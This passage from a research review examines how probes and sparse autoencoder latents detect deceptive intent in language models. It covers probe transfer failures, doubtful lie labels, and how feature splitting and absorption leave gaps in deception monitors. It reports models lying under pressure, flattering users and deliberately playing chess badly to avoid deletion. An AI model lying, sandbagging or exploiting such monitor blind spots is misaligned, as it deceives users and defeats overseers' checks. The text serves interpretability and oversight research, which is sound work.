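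Adding the knowledge direction to the direction from deceptive characters is a crude way to combine the parts. In Llama, the sum beat the character direction alone by 0.066 on identically worded denials, but did no better on average. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, rather than 1% of ordinary chat, none of six detectors caught half of the lies in any model, far below 95% to 99%.

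Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) conclude in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that deception is too varied for a single probe. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the domain of the training facts only 2.5%. Across ten test datasets, the standard instruction gave an average AUROC of 0.689, the best single alternative gave 0.721, and picking the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797. The last figure is too optimistic for practice, since the team picked each dataset's probe by its test score. On lies that contradict known facts under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, while one trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

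Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Their success within datasets and poor transfer between them would be expected if deception had no general direction. The same results would be equally expected if the probes had learned correlates of deception, because a probe trained within one dataset can use anything that distinguishes its lies. Natarajan and colleagues did not report a probe trained on nine datasets and tested on the tenth, which would help distinguish these explanations.

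### Sycophancy and reversed expectations

The probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* transferred well between facts, definitions, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored only about 0.55 on two special kinds of lie. One was sycophancy, in which the model drops its own earlier answer to agree with a wrong answer from a user who claims to have a relevant degree. Transfer to sycophancy was better in Llama-70B before it was trained as a chat assistant (0.74) than after (0.62), so this training may have made the model represent sycophantic lies less like other lies.

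Still, this gap can arise even when the mechanism is shared. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared directions for sycophancy and lying in individual attention heads that mattered for both, and found cosines between 0.43 and 0.81. Probes trained on the whole residual stream had a cosine of only about 0.1. A proposed explanation is that these probes also pick up task-specific features. When the probe was restricted to the subspace shared by both tasks, transfer in a small Gemma model reached 0.83. Ordinary probe training had therefore failed to isolate a direction common to both tasks.

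The other special kind came from a prompt asking the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects falsehoods, so the dataset labels true statements as lies. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, well below chance. But under the traditional definition, a statement the speaker believes is never a lie, and a true statement from a supposed liar is at most a double bluff. The probe's failure may therefore be due more to the labels than to the model.

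The single probe trained on all the domains also did well on both special kinds. This result rules out the kind of complete reversal that makes XOR unreadable, but it doesn't rule out a patchwork.

### Lies that models produced themselves in 12 settings

Poor training data could explain some of these failures, especially if researchers wrote the training lies for the model. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. They set up 12 situations designed to elicit lies and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. Models contradicted facts under pressure, agreed with mistaken users, or played chess badly after a warning that a high rating would lead to their deletion. To identify a lie, the team asked a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure,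 and had GPT-5 review any contradiction between the answers.

Their detectors were Gemma 3 models fine-tuned to answer whether they had lied, rather than linear probes. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data. On the held-out half, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this fine-tuning. Combining more kinds of lie in training did not help. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to draw with text characters did transfer to deliberate mistakes in chess, but almost nothing else helped to detect such underperformance.

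Hopkins and colleagues think the detectors learned the surface form of each setting, and similarity of form predicted transfer better than their categories of lies did. The labels are also doubtful. GPT-5 changed about 25% of them, and 46% in a setting that tested whether a model judges statements more leniently when they are presented as its own. GPT-5 was instructed not to infer intent, so a "lie" here is a contradiction and not necessarily an attempt to mislead.

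In one setting, a star marked the correct answers in a few examples, then appeared next to a wrong answer. A model that chose the starred answer and justified it without mentioning the star counted as lying about its reasoning. But the model may have had no access to the reason for its choice and made up a plausible one. In that case, there would be no deceptive intent for a detector to find.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether the lies share a direction, because a model asked "did you lie?" may not use a direction that a probe would find in its activations. Prompting the larger Qwen3-235B gave AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, so the lies were often recognisable from the transcript, but this doesn't show what the lying model represented while it lied.

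### The labelling problem

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has the examples needed to test a detector of *strategic* deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Two of their reasons are habit and role-play, and the third is that a prompt can change what the model believes. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, though it nearly always stepped out of its MASK roles when asked. A model that has come to believe it is Qwen is not lying when it says so, even if it gives another name in a neutral conversation.

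Deceptive intent is harder to identify in language models than in animals. A biologist knows roughly what a dog wants and can infer what it believes from its actions. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, and in a plain conversation it takes no actions that could contradict its words.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem:

- Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false and leave intent aside, as Liars' Bench does. Every such label still depends on a belief, and misleading truths escape.
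- They could use the model's written reasoning. If it writes out a plan to deceive, the label is hardly in doubt, but a model that deceives without writing the plan down would count as honest.
- They could plant a belief by fine-tuning the model on invented documents. This sometimes works, but someone then has to check that the model holds the belief, which raises the original difficulty again.
- They could study agents, whose actions may contradict what they say. Smith and colleagues are hopeful about this, although realistic tasks also offer more innocent explanations.
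- They could train on simple cases and hope that the detector generalizes. It might, but without clear cases of strategic deception nobody could confirm it.

Better labels do not necessarily improve the detectors' results. Al Zami and colleagues cite Cooney and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned to lie often don't hold the belief they supposedly deny. When Cooney and colleagues built models whose beliefs they had verified, detectors that read activations did much worse, while a judge that read the written reasoning still did well. If this result holds, wrong labels may have made some detectors look better than they are.

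The argument also applies to the successes. If a model treats the insider-trading scenario as a story about a trading bot, then the probe's 95% to 99% detection rate is for role-played deception. An overseer might still find such a probe useful, but nobody knows how well it would detect deception by a model with an aim of its own.

### The third premise and how to test it

The third premise, that a model may hold deceptive intent only as a joint pattern, remains a possibility. The need to connect an aim to a particular claim supports it somewhat, but the probe experiments make it less likely, at least for the kinds of lie they cover. Directions for instructed and uninstructed deception overlap, probes trained on several kinds of lie usually rank a new kind well above chance, and correlates or doubtful labels could explain most of the failures. If lies were conjunctions without a direction,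 adding pairwise interaction terms to probes should help, but Moustafa and colleagues found no consistent gain from them. These results concern lies or obedience to an instruction to deceive, and none of them establishes a general direction for deceptive intent.

An experiment to test the premise would vary falsehood, belief and aim separately while keeping the sentence the same. One could fine-tune a model on documents about several hundred obscure facts, such as the opening dates of bridges, with the wrong date in half of the documents. The model then sends someone a date that either matches or contradicts what it read. In half of the trials, it earns a point if the recipient accepts the date. In the other half, it earns the point just for sending the message, and the recipient knows that the message only tests the connection. Combining the two options for each factor gives eight cases.

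| The date is | The model takes it to be | Aims to be believed | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes | sincere answer |
| false | true | yes | honest error |
| true | false | yes | failed lie, as in *The Wall* |
| false | false | yes | ordinary lie |
| true | true | no | test message |
| false | true | no | test message with an unnoticed error |
| true | false | no | test message the model wrongly thinks false |
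| false | false | no | test message known to be false |

Only the failed lie and the ordinary lie involve deceptive intent. A probe that responds to actual falsehood would not distinguish honest errors from lies, and one that responds to believed falsehood would flag two of the test messages.

The labels also need checking. To test what the model believes, the experimenter could ask it to bet on the correct date in the same conversation. To test whether it was lying to convince the recipient, the experimenter could add a small bonus for accuracy and tell the model that the recipient has already settled on the false date. If so, the model should now switch to the date it believes. As a further control, the experimenter could have the model mention the false date only to correct it, like the doctor with the antibiotics.

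The analysis would split the average activations in the eight cases into contributions from falsehood, belief and aim, plus their interactions, as Houghton and colleagues did for words and word classes. It would repeat this in many settings, such as sales, medicine and games, and test each direction in a setting left out of training. If belief and aim have directions that carry over but don't interact, the model represents the parts without combining them, and an overseer can try adding the readings. An interaction that points the same way in every setting would be a direction for deceptive intent. The worry about conjunctions would be confirmed only if a probe could detect lies within each setting, but neither the interaction nor any sum of the parts carried over to a new one.

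## Feature splitting: one concept spread over several latents

Even if a language model has one direction for deceptive intent that works in every setting, a dictionary may split it into several latents, such as one for lies in games, another for lies about trades and another for lies to a user. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines this feature splitting as occurring when a broad latent in a small dictionary is active on roughly the same inputs as several latents in a larger dictionary combined, with almost no overlap between the inputs of those several latents.

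Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "feature splitting" in *Towards Monosemanticity*, after training dictionaries of different sizes on a one-layer language model. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary of 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Together, the three latents activated on about the same text as the original one. One tended to activate on letters and another on digits. The team could not interpret the third until they decoded the strings that activated it and found readable text.

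Some of these distinctions matter to the model. Its tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit never follows a single-digit token. Accordingly, the latent for digits promoted digits as the next token much less than the latent for letters did. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries only summarise. But latents could merge as well as split from one dictionary to the next larger one, so they did not form a simple tree.

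When a latent splits, an overseer can lose the general concept even if each resulting latent is easy to interpret. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for full stops, commas and question marks. The dictionary then has no latent for punctuation in general, although the model may use that concept.

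### Measuring a split

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured splitting by training *k-sparse probes*, linear probes that may use only $k$ latents, to recognise the first letter of a token. They trained a probe on all latents with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, kept the $k$ latents with the largest weights, and trained an ordinary probe on those. They scored each probe by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged tokens that start with the letter) and recall (the share of tokens starting with the letter that the probe flags). They counted a split if increasing $k$ by one raised F1 by more than 0.03.

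In a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents, two latents matched the letter L. Latent 7112 was active on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and latent 7657 on those starting with a capital. F1 rose clearly when the probe could use both, while a second latent made little difference for the letter N. For example, if half the L tokens were lower-case and one latent caught exactly those, its precision would be 1, its recall 0.5 and its F1 0.67. Adding a perfect latent for capitals would raise F1 to 1. The measured increases were smaller, between 0.05 and 0.1, and Chanin and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.03 after looking at such cases.

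They found more splitting in sparser dictionaries, where fewer latents are active on each token. They don't think splitting is necessarily a problem, because both L latents are easy to find and either level of detail may be useful. But the method needs labels, and it is much easier to label whether a token starts with L than whether a statement is meant to deceive. If the deception labels are doubtful, a second latent might raise F1 only because it tracks something that happens to accompany lies in the test data.

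### Why combinations get latents of their own

The sparsity penalty favours latents for combinations of concepts. When two concepts with perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1 always appear together, replacing their separate latents with one for $u + v$ lowers the L1 penalty (the sum of the latent values) from 2 to about 1.41. For $n$ such concepts, the penalty falls from $n$ to $\sqrt n$, so for ten concepts it falls from 10 to about 3.2.

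Usually the concepts also appear alone, and a dictionary with a latent to spare can handle every case. Let $a$ and $b$ be the activation's readings along $u$ and $v$, each 0 or 1, and let the three latents have the values

$$s_1=\max(0,\,a-b),\qquad s_2=\max(0,\,b-a),\qquad s_3=\sqrt2\,\max(0,\,a+b-1),$$

with dictionary entries $u$, $v$ and $(u+v)/\sqrt2$. Each formula has the form of an ordinary SAE encoder. The reconstruction is perfect in all four cases, and at most one latent is active at a time. The offset of −1 keeps $s_3$ at zero unless both concepts are present, which makes it a detector for the conjunction. If both are present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the average penalty falls by $(2-\sqrt2)\,p$, or about $0.59\,p$, compared with two separate latents.

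JumpReLU SAEs, the kind in Gemma Scope, penalise the number of active latents, using an approximate gradient. Giving a combination of concepts its own latent reduces this penalty even more, because one latent is active instead of two. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each colour-shape pair, and represent the blue square with just one.

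Sparsity penalties do not always favour latents for combinations of concepts over latents for separate concepts. The discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, includes a counterexample with two sets of nine concepts, where three from each set are active. If each concept has its own latent, six latents are active at once. If each latent instead represents a pair, with one concept from each set, nine are active, assuming every pair present activates its latent. An L1 penalty would still favour the pairs, because each active pair latent needs a value of only $\sqrt2/3$, for a total of about 4.2 instead of 6. The kind of penalty therefore helps determine which combinations a dictionary contains.

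With enough latents, splitting can continue until the dictionary catalogues the data rather than the model's concepts. Dorrell (2026) points out in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that whenever two latents with different dictionary entries are active on one activation, a spare latent pointing at that activation can rebuild it just as well for a smaller L1 penalty. A wide enough dictionary can therefore reach its lowest loss with a separate latent for each direction in which the data lie from a common centre, and at the extreme with one for each data point.

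Real dictionaries are far smaller, so they can include only some of the possible latents. When Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four concepts that appeared independently, it recovered all four perfectly. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes choosing dictionaries by description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the activations. A latent for "A and B" always reduces the number of active latents, but it shortens the description only if A and B appear together often enough.

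### Toy models and what they can establish

A concept can split even if it has no parts. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data formed two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two for every penalty weight tested up to about 7. Makelov and colleagues also studied sentences with two names in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They found that information about which name came first was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no apparent theme. Finding many narrow latents is therefore weak evidence that the model makes that many distinctions.

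Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features*, built a toy model in which each input contained two concepts, either $x_1$ or $x_2$ and either $y_1$ or $y_2$. A small network compressed the inputs to two dimensions. SAEs trained on the compressed inputs mostly learned pairs, such as "$x_2$ with $y_1$", which looked like a failure to find the true concepts.

A commenter objected that pairs of concepts described these data better than single concepts did, and Anders largely agreed. In one version of the experiment, the two concepts always had equal strength, so every activation lay on a diagonal between the single-concept directions. In another, the strengths varied independently, so the activations filled a square, which extends farthest along its diagonals. A version in which 75% of inputs contained only one concept is more informative. The SAEs found the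 single concepts more often there, but still not reliably. Incomplete training may partly explain this, since another commenter noted that many of the SAEs had not come close to the lowest possible loss.

### The dispute over canonical units

Leask and colleagues tested whether "true features" can be found in real models. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 small, and also used two from Gemma Scope.

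To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Latents that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while those that worsened it duplicated information already there. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 between dictionary entries separated the two kinds fairly well in GPT-2. Of 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding all the unmatched latents reduced the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%. Some of the remaining latents resembled several latents from the smaller dictionary, as a latent for blue squares would resemble both "blue" and "square".

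To test atomicity, the team trained a second SAE on the dictionary entries of the first. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 latents and learned to reconstruct 49,152 entries, using about four of its latents for each. It broke an "Einstein" latent into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the correct latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE about the size of the meta-SAE. So the larger dictionary's latents were, to a considerable extent, combinations of concepts that a smaller dictionary represents separately.

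Still, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary entries. Shi and colleagues also object that it reconstructs these entries without testing activations or interventions, so it does not show what the model treats as a unit. A model could well use "Einstein" as a whole, for example to predict the word "relativity", even if the vector for "Einstein" is close to a sum of simpler vectors.

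Dictionaries of the same size agree much better. Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents from different random starting points, and 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other. The latents are therefore reproducible, but both dictionaries minimised the same loss on the same data and could share the same distortions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) shows that SAEs can also miss concepts whose geometry does not fit the assumptions built into their architecture.

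*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that no method can determine whether a model uses a concept as one unit or several by looking at one layer's activations alone. Suppose a layer represents red and blue squares and circles. Later layers might use colour and shape separately, or they might respond to each combination as a unit, and the activations could be identical in both cases. One reply in the discussion is that a latent for red squares is still informative, because together with one for red circles it covers everything red. This reply is persuasive for monitoring, since latents can detect a concept by covering it together, even if they don't match the units the model uses. The objection still applies to claims about how a model produces a lie.

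*Matryoshka* SAEs are designed to keep the general latents by training nested dictionaries together, so that a small set of latents must reconstruct the activation without the rest. Shi and colleagues caution that this imposes a hierarchy in advance and does not show that the model uses one.

### Conjunctions that the dictionary adds

The fourth premise of the argument from cortex was that sparse dictionaries fail to recover joint patterns. The three-latent dictionary above is a counterexample. If $a$ again stands for taking a statement to be false and $b$ for wanting someone to believe it, then $s_1$ is active on fiction, $s_2$ on sincere answers and $s_3$ on lies. The dictionary has a latent for lies even though the activations contain no interaction term.

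No linear probe can read XOR from these activations, but after splitting, XOR equals $s_1+s_2$, so a linear probe on the latents can read it perfectly. The encoder's cut-off at zero provides the necessary nonlinearity. Splitting can therefore expose a conjunction-only concept to a monitor, the opposite of what the fourth premise predicts.

The same fact makes latents weaker evidence about what the model computes. A latent that is active only on lies might reflect a combination that the SAE computes but the model does not. To test this, one could add each part of the combination to the activations separately, then both together, and check whether their joint effect on the model's output differs from the sum of their separate effects.

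The counterexample also doesn't guarantee a latent for lies in practice. The saving of $0.59\,p$ depends on how often the parts appear together in the SAE's training text. If they appear together on only one token in 100,000, a dictionary of limited size will probably gain more from other latents.

### A family of latents for lying

Suppose that lying adds a vector $u$ to the activation in every context, and that games, trades and conversations with users add $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$. All four vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. A lie in a game is then $u+t_1$. Representing it with a single latent for "lying in a game" gives an L1 sparsity penalty of 1.41, compared with 2 for separate latents for lying and for games. A large dictionary may therefore contain three narrow latents for lying and no general one.

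A monitor can watch all three and raise an alarm when any of them is active. This union works as well as a general latent if lies occur only in those contexts and someone has found every latent in the family. Each latent must also have a low false-alarm rate, because false alarms add up across latents. If each of ten latents crosses its threshold on 1% of harmless transcripts, the union flags up to 10% of them.

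Suppose the model now lies in a medical consultation, giving the activation $u+t_4$. The latent for lying in games does not fire on lies about trades, which have their own latent, so its threshold must be higher than the input it gets from $u$ alone. The medical lie gives it only that input, because $t_4$ is perpendicular to the latent's other component, so it does not fire. Neither do the other two latents, for the same reason. The union of the three therefore misses every medical lie, even though the model has a perfect general direction for lying.

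The dictionary entries can still help. Each is $(u+t_k)/\sqrt2$, so any two have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Their average points mostly along $u$, with a cosine of 0.87 for three contexts and 0.95 for ten. An overseer could read activations along the average of the three, scaled to length 1. The medical lie would then score 0.87 and an honest statement in a game 0.29. If the model instead represented lies in each context with a separate, perpendicular vector, the entries would have a similarity near zero and their average would miss the medical lie. Comparing entries is a quick first test of whether the dictionary has split a general direction or the model never had one, though what the entries share might be tone or topic rather than deception.

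Experiments also suggest that latents may not carry over to new cases. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* reports that SAEs fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations, and attributes this more to the learned dictionary than to the encoder. According to Shi and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes trained on latents, including when the data changed between training and use. These probes did better than ordinary linear probes on the activations for some datasets, but worse on average.

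Latents can also change their meaning in unfamiliar text. Dorrell derived conditions that the latents of any optimal dictionary must satisfy. They imply that no latent may be active only when another is. A GPT-2 dictionary passed this test on all of roughly 14 million pairs of latents when the text resembled its training data, but some pairs failed on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One latent that had marked occasional French loan words was active across much of the French text. An overseer who chose deception latents on ordinary web text and then monitors a coding agent could face the same problem. The check needs no labels, so the overseer could run it on the agent's own transcripts first. A failure would be a good reason to stop relying on the latents, though a pass would not prove that they still mean the same thing.

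## Feature absorption: general latents with gaps

Splitting can leave a dictionary with no general latent for a concept, but an overseer who looks for one will notice that it is missing. Feature absorption is harder to spot. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for fruit and another for bananas. The fruit latent may be active on apples, pears and plums but not on bananas, because the banana latent is active there instead. Someone who reads the passages where the fruit latent is active will find fruit in all of them and nothing to show that bananas are missing.

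### Why a general latent falls silent

Absorption arises when concepts form a hierarchy. Chanin and colleagues call one concept a parent and another its child if the child never appears without the parent. Every banana is a fruit, so "fruit" is a parent of "banana".

They demonstrated the effect in the toy model mentioned earlier, in which an SAE with four latents perfectly recovered four independent concepts. The concepts had perpendicular directions of length 1 in a space of 50 dimensions. One of them, P, was present in 25% of the activations and each of the others in 5%. Chanin and colleagues then changed one thing: a rarer concept, C, could now appear only together with P, although it was still present in 5% of the activations. The SAE recovered the two unrelated concepts as before. For P and C, whose directions are $p$ and $c$, it learned this:

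| Latent | Active when | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| General | P is present without C | $p$ |
| Narrow | C is present | $p + c$ |

The general latent's dictionary entry still matches P's direction exactly, yet the latent misses a fifth of P's occurrences.

Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss. They considered a family of SAEs with a parameter $\delta$, which runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The general latent reads along $p-\delta c$ and writes $p$. The narrow latent reads along $c$ and writes $c+\delta p$. When only P is present, the activation is $p$, the latent values are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is $p$. When both are present, the latent values are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

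$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c+\delta p) = p + c.$$

The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every $\delta$. In the toy model, P appears alone in 20% of activations and with C in 5%, so the average sum of latent values is

$$0.20 + 0.05\,(2-\delta).$$

The penalty falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Since more absorption lowers the penalty and doesn't worsen reconstruction, training favours it. This penalty leaves out the lengths of the dictionary entries. Including them, as in the loss given at the start, makes the reduction smaller (0.27 instead of 0.25 at full absorption), but the penalty still falls all the way from $\delta=0$ to $\delta=1$. The proof doesn't rule out a better solution outside this family, but ordinary training did arrive at full absorption in the toy model.

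Absorption can leave gaps even in a dictionary with exactly one latent per concept. The three-latent dictionary in the previous section needed an extra latent for the combination because each concept also appeared alone. A child concept never appears without its parent, so two latents are enough.

The gaps can be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of P vary a little, the general latent stayed weakly active when C was present, with a value of 0.22 instead of 1, and turned off only when P was weaker than usual. They call this *partial absorption*. The narrow latent adds P and C in a fixed proportion, so the general latent has to make up the difference. A weaker version also appeared when C occurred without P 5% of the time, so absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy.

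Absorption does not depend on a penalty on latent values either. It also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no such penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest latent values in each batch of activations. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *C2R* that this happens because, when one latent represents what would otherwise take two, the SAE can keep another latent's value to represent something else.

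### A latent for S that misses "short"

To look for absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of single words and trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the word. They then looked for the Gemma Scope latent that best matched each probe. No dictionary's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with few active latents per token, and low precision and high recall in dictionaries with many.

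In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents at layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to track words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most of these words but not on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its dictionary entry has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 normally is on an S word, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

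Chanin and colleagues then set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score for the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered the relative score by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. The latent might have mattered for some property of the word other than its spelling, so they removed the probe's direction from the latent's dictionary entry and repeated the test. The effect disappeared, which shows that the "short" latent had been supplying the information that "short" starts with S.

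The model had a usable direction for the letter throughout. The gap was in the dictionary, and the label "starts with S" hid it.

### Measuring absorption

Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a metric:

1. Find the main latents for a letter with the test for splitting from the previous section.
2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample.
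3. Estimate how much removing each active latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the linear probe correctly identifies as starting with the letter. The authors chose the thresholds by inspecting cases, but they report that any cosine threshold up to 0.05, or any lead between 0.5 and 3, would work about as well.

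They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. The absorption rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity, and showed no clear pattern across layers. A larger dictionary has more narrow latents that can activate in place of the general one, and greater sparsity increases the benefit of keeping the general latent inactive.

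In later tests, the absorption rate varies widely with sparsity. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports a rate of 49% for a BatchTopK dictionary with about 40 active latents per token. Jin and colleagues measured 19% in a dictionary of the same type and size, trained on the same text collection, with 100 active latents. The rate also varies between models. With 100 active latents at layer 20, they measured 15% in Llama-3-8B and 0.7% in Qwen3-8B. *SAEBench* (2025), the benchmark that supplies most of these later tests, advises comparing methods over a range of sparsities because many of its scores depend strongly on sparsity.

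The original metric probably undercounts absorption. It requires the main latents to be completely inactive, so it misses partial absorption. It also requires one dominant replacement, so it misses cases where two or three narrow latents jointly replace the main ones. The metric stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model answers, and removing a latent at the word has little effect. SAEBench's version adds an "absorption fraction", which, as *Feature Hedging* (2025) explains, also detects a general latent that is active but weaker than it should be.

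### Deceptive intent as a parent and as a child

Bluffing in a game, concealing an insider trade and falsely denying knowledge all involve deceptive intent. If a dictionary has a latent for bluffs, absorption predicts that this latent will also carry the general direction for deceptive intent, and that the general latent for deceptive intent will not activate on bluffs.

Deceptive intent is also a child feature, and its parents are its two parts: the belief that a statement is false and the aim of having someone believe it. Here the deception latent is the narrow one, and absorption produces the three-latent dictionary from the previous section. An overseer who overlooked the deception latent, perhaps because it was badly labeled, might try to detect lies by adding the latents for the two parts, but both are zero on every lie. Adding linear probes for the two parts would still work, because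 the activation contains both directions.

The two relations can also combine. A bluff latent could absorb the general direction for deceptive intent as well as the directions for both parts. A single latent labelled "bluffing in card games" would then be active, while all the latents an overseer is monitoring would be inactive.

Whether narrow latents win depends partly on how many kinds of deception occur together. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, compared the cost of describing a family of concepts with one general latent or with a latent for each member. Suppose each of $k$ members present adds the same shared direction plus a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$, and each active latent costs $\lambda$. The narrow latents reconstruct the activation perfectly at a cost of $\lambda k$. The general latent costs $\lambda$ but misses the perpendicular parts, which adds an error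 of $\alpha^2 k$. The general latent is cheaper only if

$$\lambda \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

Zhang and colleagues call this outcome absorption, but it is the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues describe, since here the narrow latents disappear. When just one member is present, the general latent has a loss of $\lambda+\alpha^2$ and the narrow one $\lambda$, so the narrow one's loss is always lower. A deceptive reply will often contain only one kind of lie, which makes a general deception latent less likely to form. But the formula assumes the dictionary has room for a latent for every kind. A real dictionary is likely to have latents only for kinds of deception that are common in its training text.

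### A thousand deceptive replies

A hypothetical example shows how absorption could affect a monitor that uses the general latent. Suppose 500 of 1,000 deceptive replies belong to ten kinds of deception that each have their own latent. If absorption is complete, the general latent is active only on the other 500, so its recall is 50%. If it is also active on 10 honest replies, its precision is 500 out of 510, or 98%. An overseer who checks it by reading the replies it flags will think it works very well.

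Measured changes over time would be misleading too. Suppose a later version of the model also gives 1,000 deceptive replies, but 800 of them now belong to the ten kinds. The general latent would be active on 200 replies instead of 500, so the monitor would show a 60% drop even though the model deceives as often as before.

Monitoring the narrow latents as well closes the gap, but only as far as the overseer can find them. If the overseer monitors six of the ten, recall in the original case rises to 80%. Absorption is also less harmful than complete splitting when the model lies in a new way. The general latent was trained to be inactive only on the ten kinds of lie, so it still activates on an eleventh kind that adds the general direction plus something unfamiliar.

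The same gaps would limit attempts to suppress deception. If an overseer sets the general latent to zero, the ten narrow latents still supply the direction for deceptive intent. Chanin and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tried to change a word's first letter by switching off one letter latent and switching on another. The change worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would predict this result, but they did not test that explanation.

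An overseer might find gaps from the dictionary's weights alone, without examples of each kind. In the proof above, the narrow latent's entry, $c+\delta p$, overlaps with the general latent's entry, $p$. But the general latent reads along $p-\delta c$, which is orthogonal to the narrow entry. The overseer could therefore search for latents whose entries resemble the general latent's entry but don't activate the general latent. The resemblance may be faint. Chanin and colleagues usually found cosines of 0.05 to 0.15 between an absorbing latent and the probe, and they warn that a mismatch between what a latent reads and what it writes can have other causes. The search would yield candidates to test, probably with many false leads.

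### How far spelling is a guide

Researchers have measured absorption mainly on first letters. Chanin and colleagues name deceptive behaviour as a case where unreliable latents would matter, but none of the experiments in this section measured absorption for deception or any other safety concept. The 50% recall above is an illustration, not an estimate.

Deception would also be harder to test, because its labels are doubtful and the metric only works on tasks the model can answer in one token.

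Spelling may also exaggerate the problem, because each letter covers thousands of words, many common enough to have their own latents. Deceptive intent may have far fewer kinds that a dictionary represents separately. Jin and colleagues compared the 26 letters and found, if anything, slightly more absorption for common letters than for rare ones. Q, J and X all had rates below 10%. If that pattern extended to concepts much rarer than any letter, absorption would affect deception less, but 26 letters are weak evidence for that.

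There is some evidence that absorption also affects concepts other than spelling. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes dictionaries for a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one was active on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, also measured absorption for families of related concepts in GPT-2. They reduced it by replacing single latents with small groups that can represent several dimensions together, though this made reconstruction somewhat worse. The rate of absorption for an abstract concept such as deceptive intent is unknown.

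### Remedies and their costs

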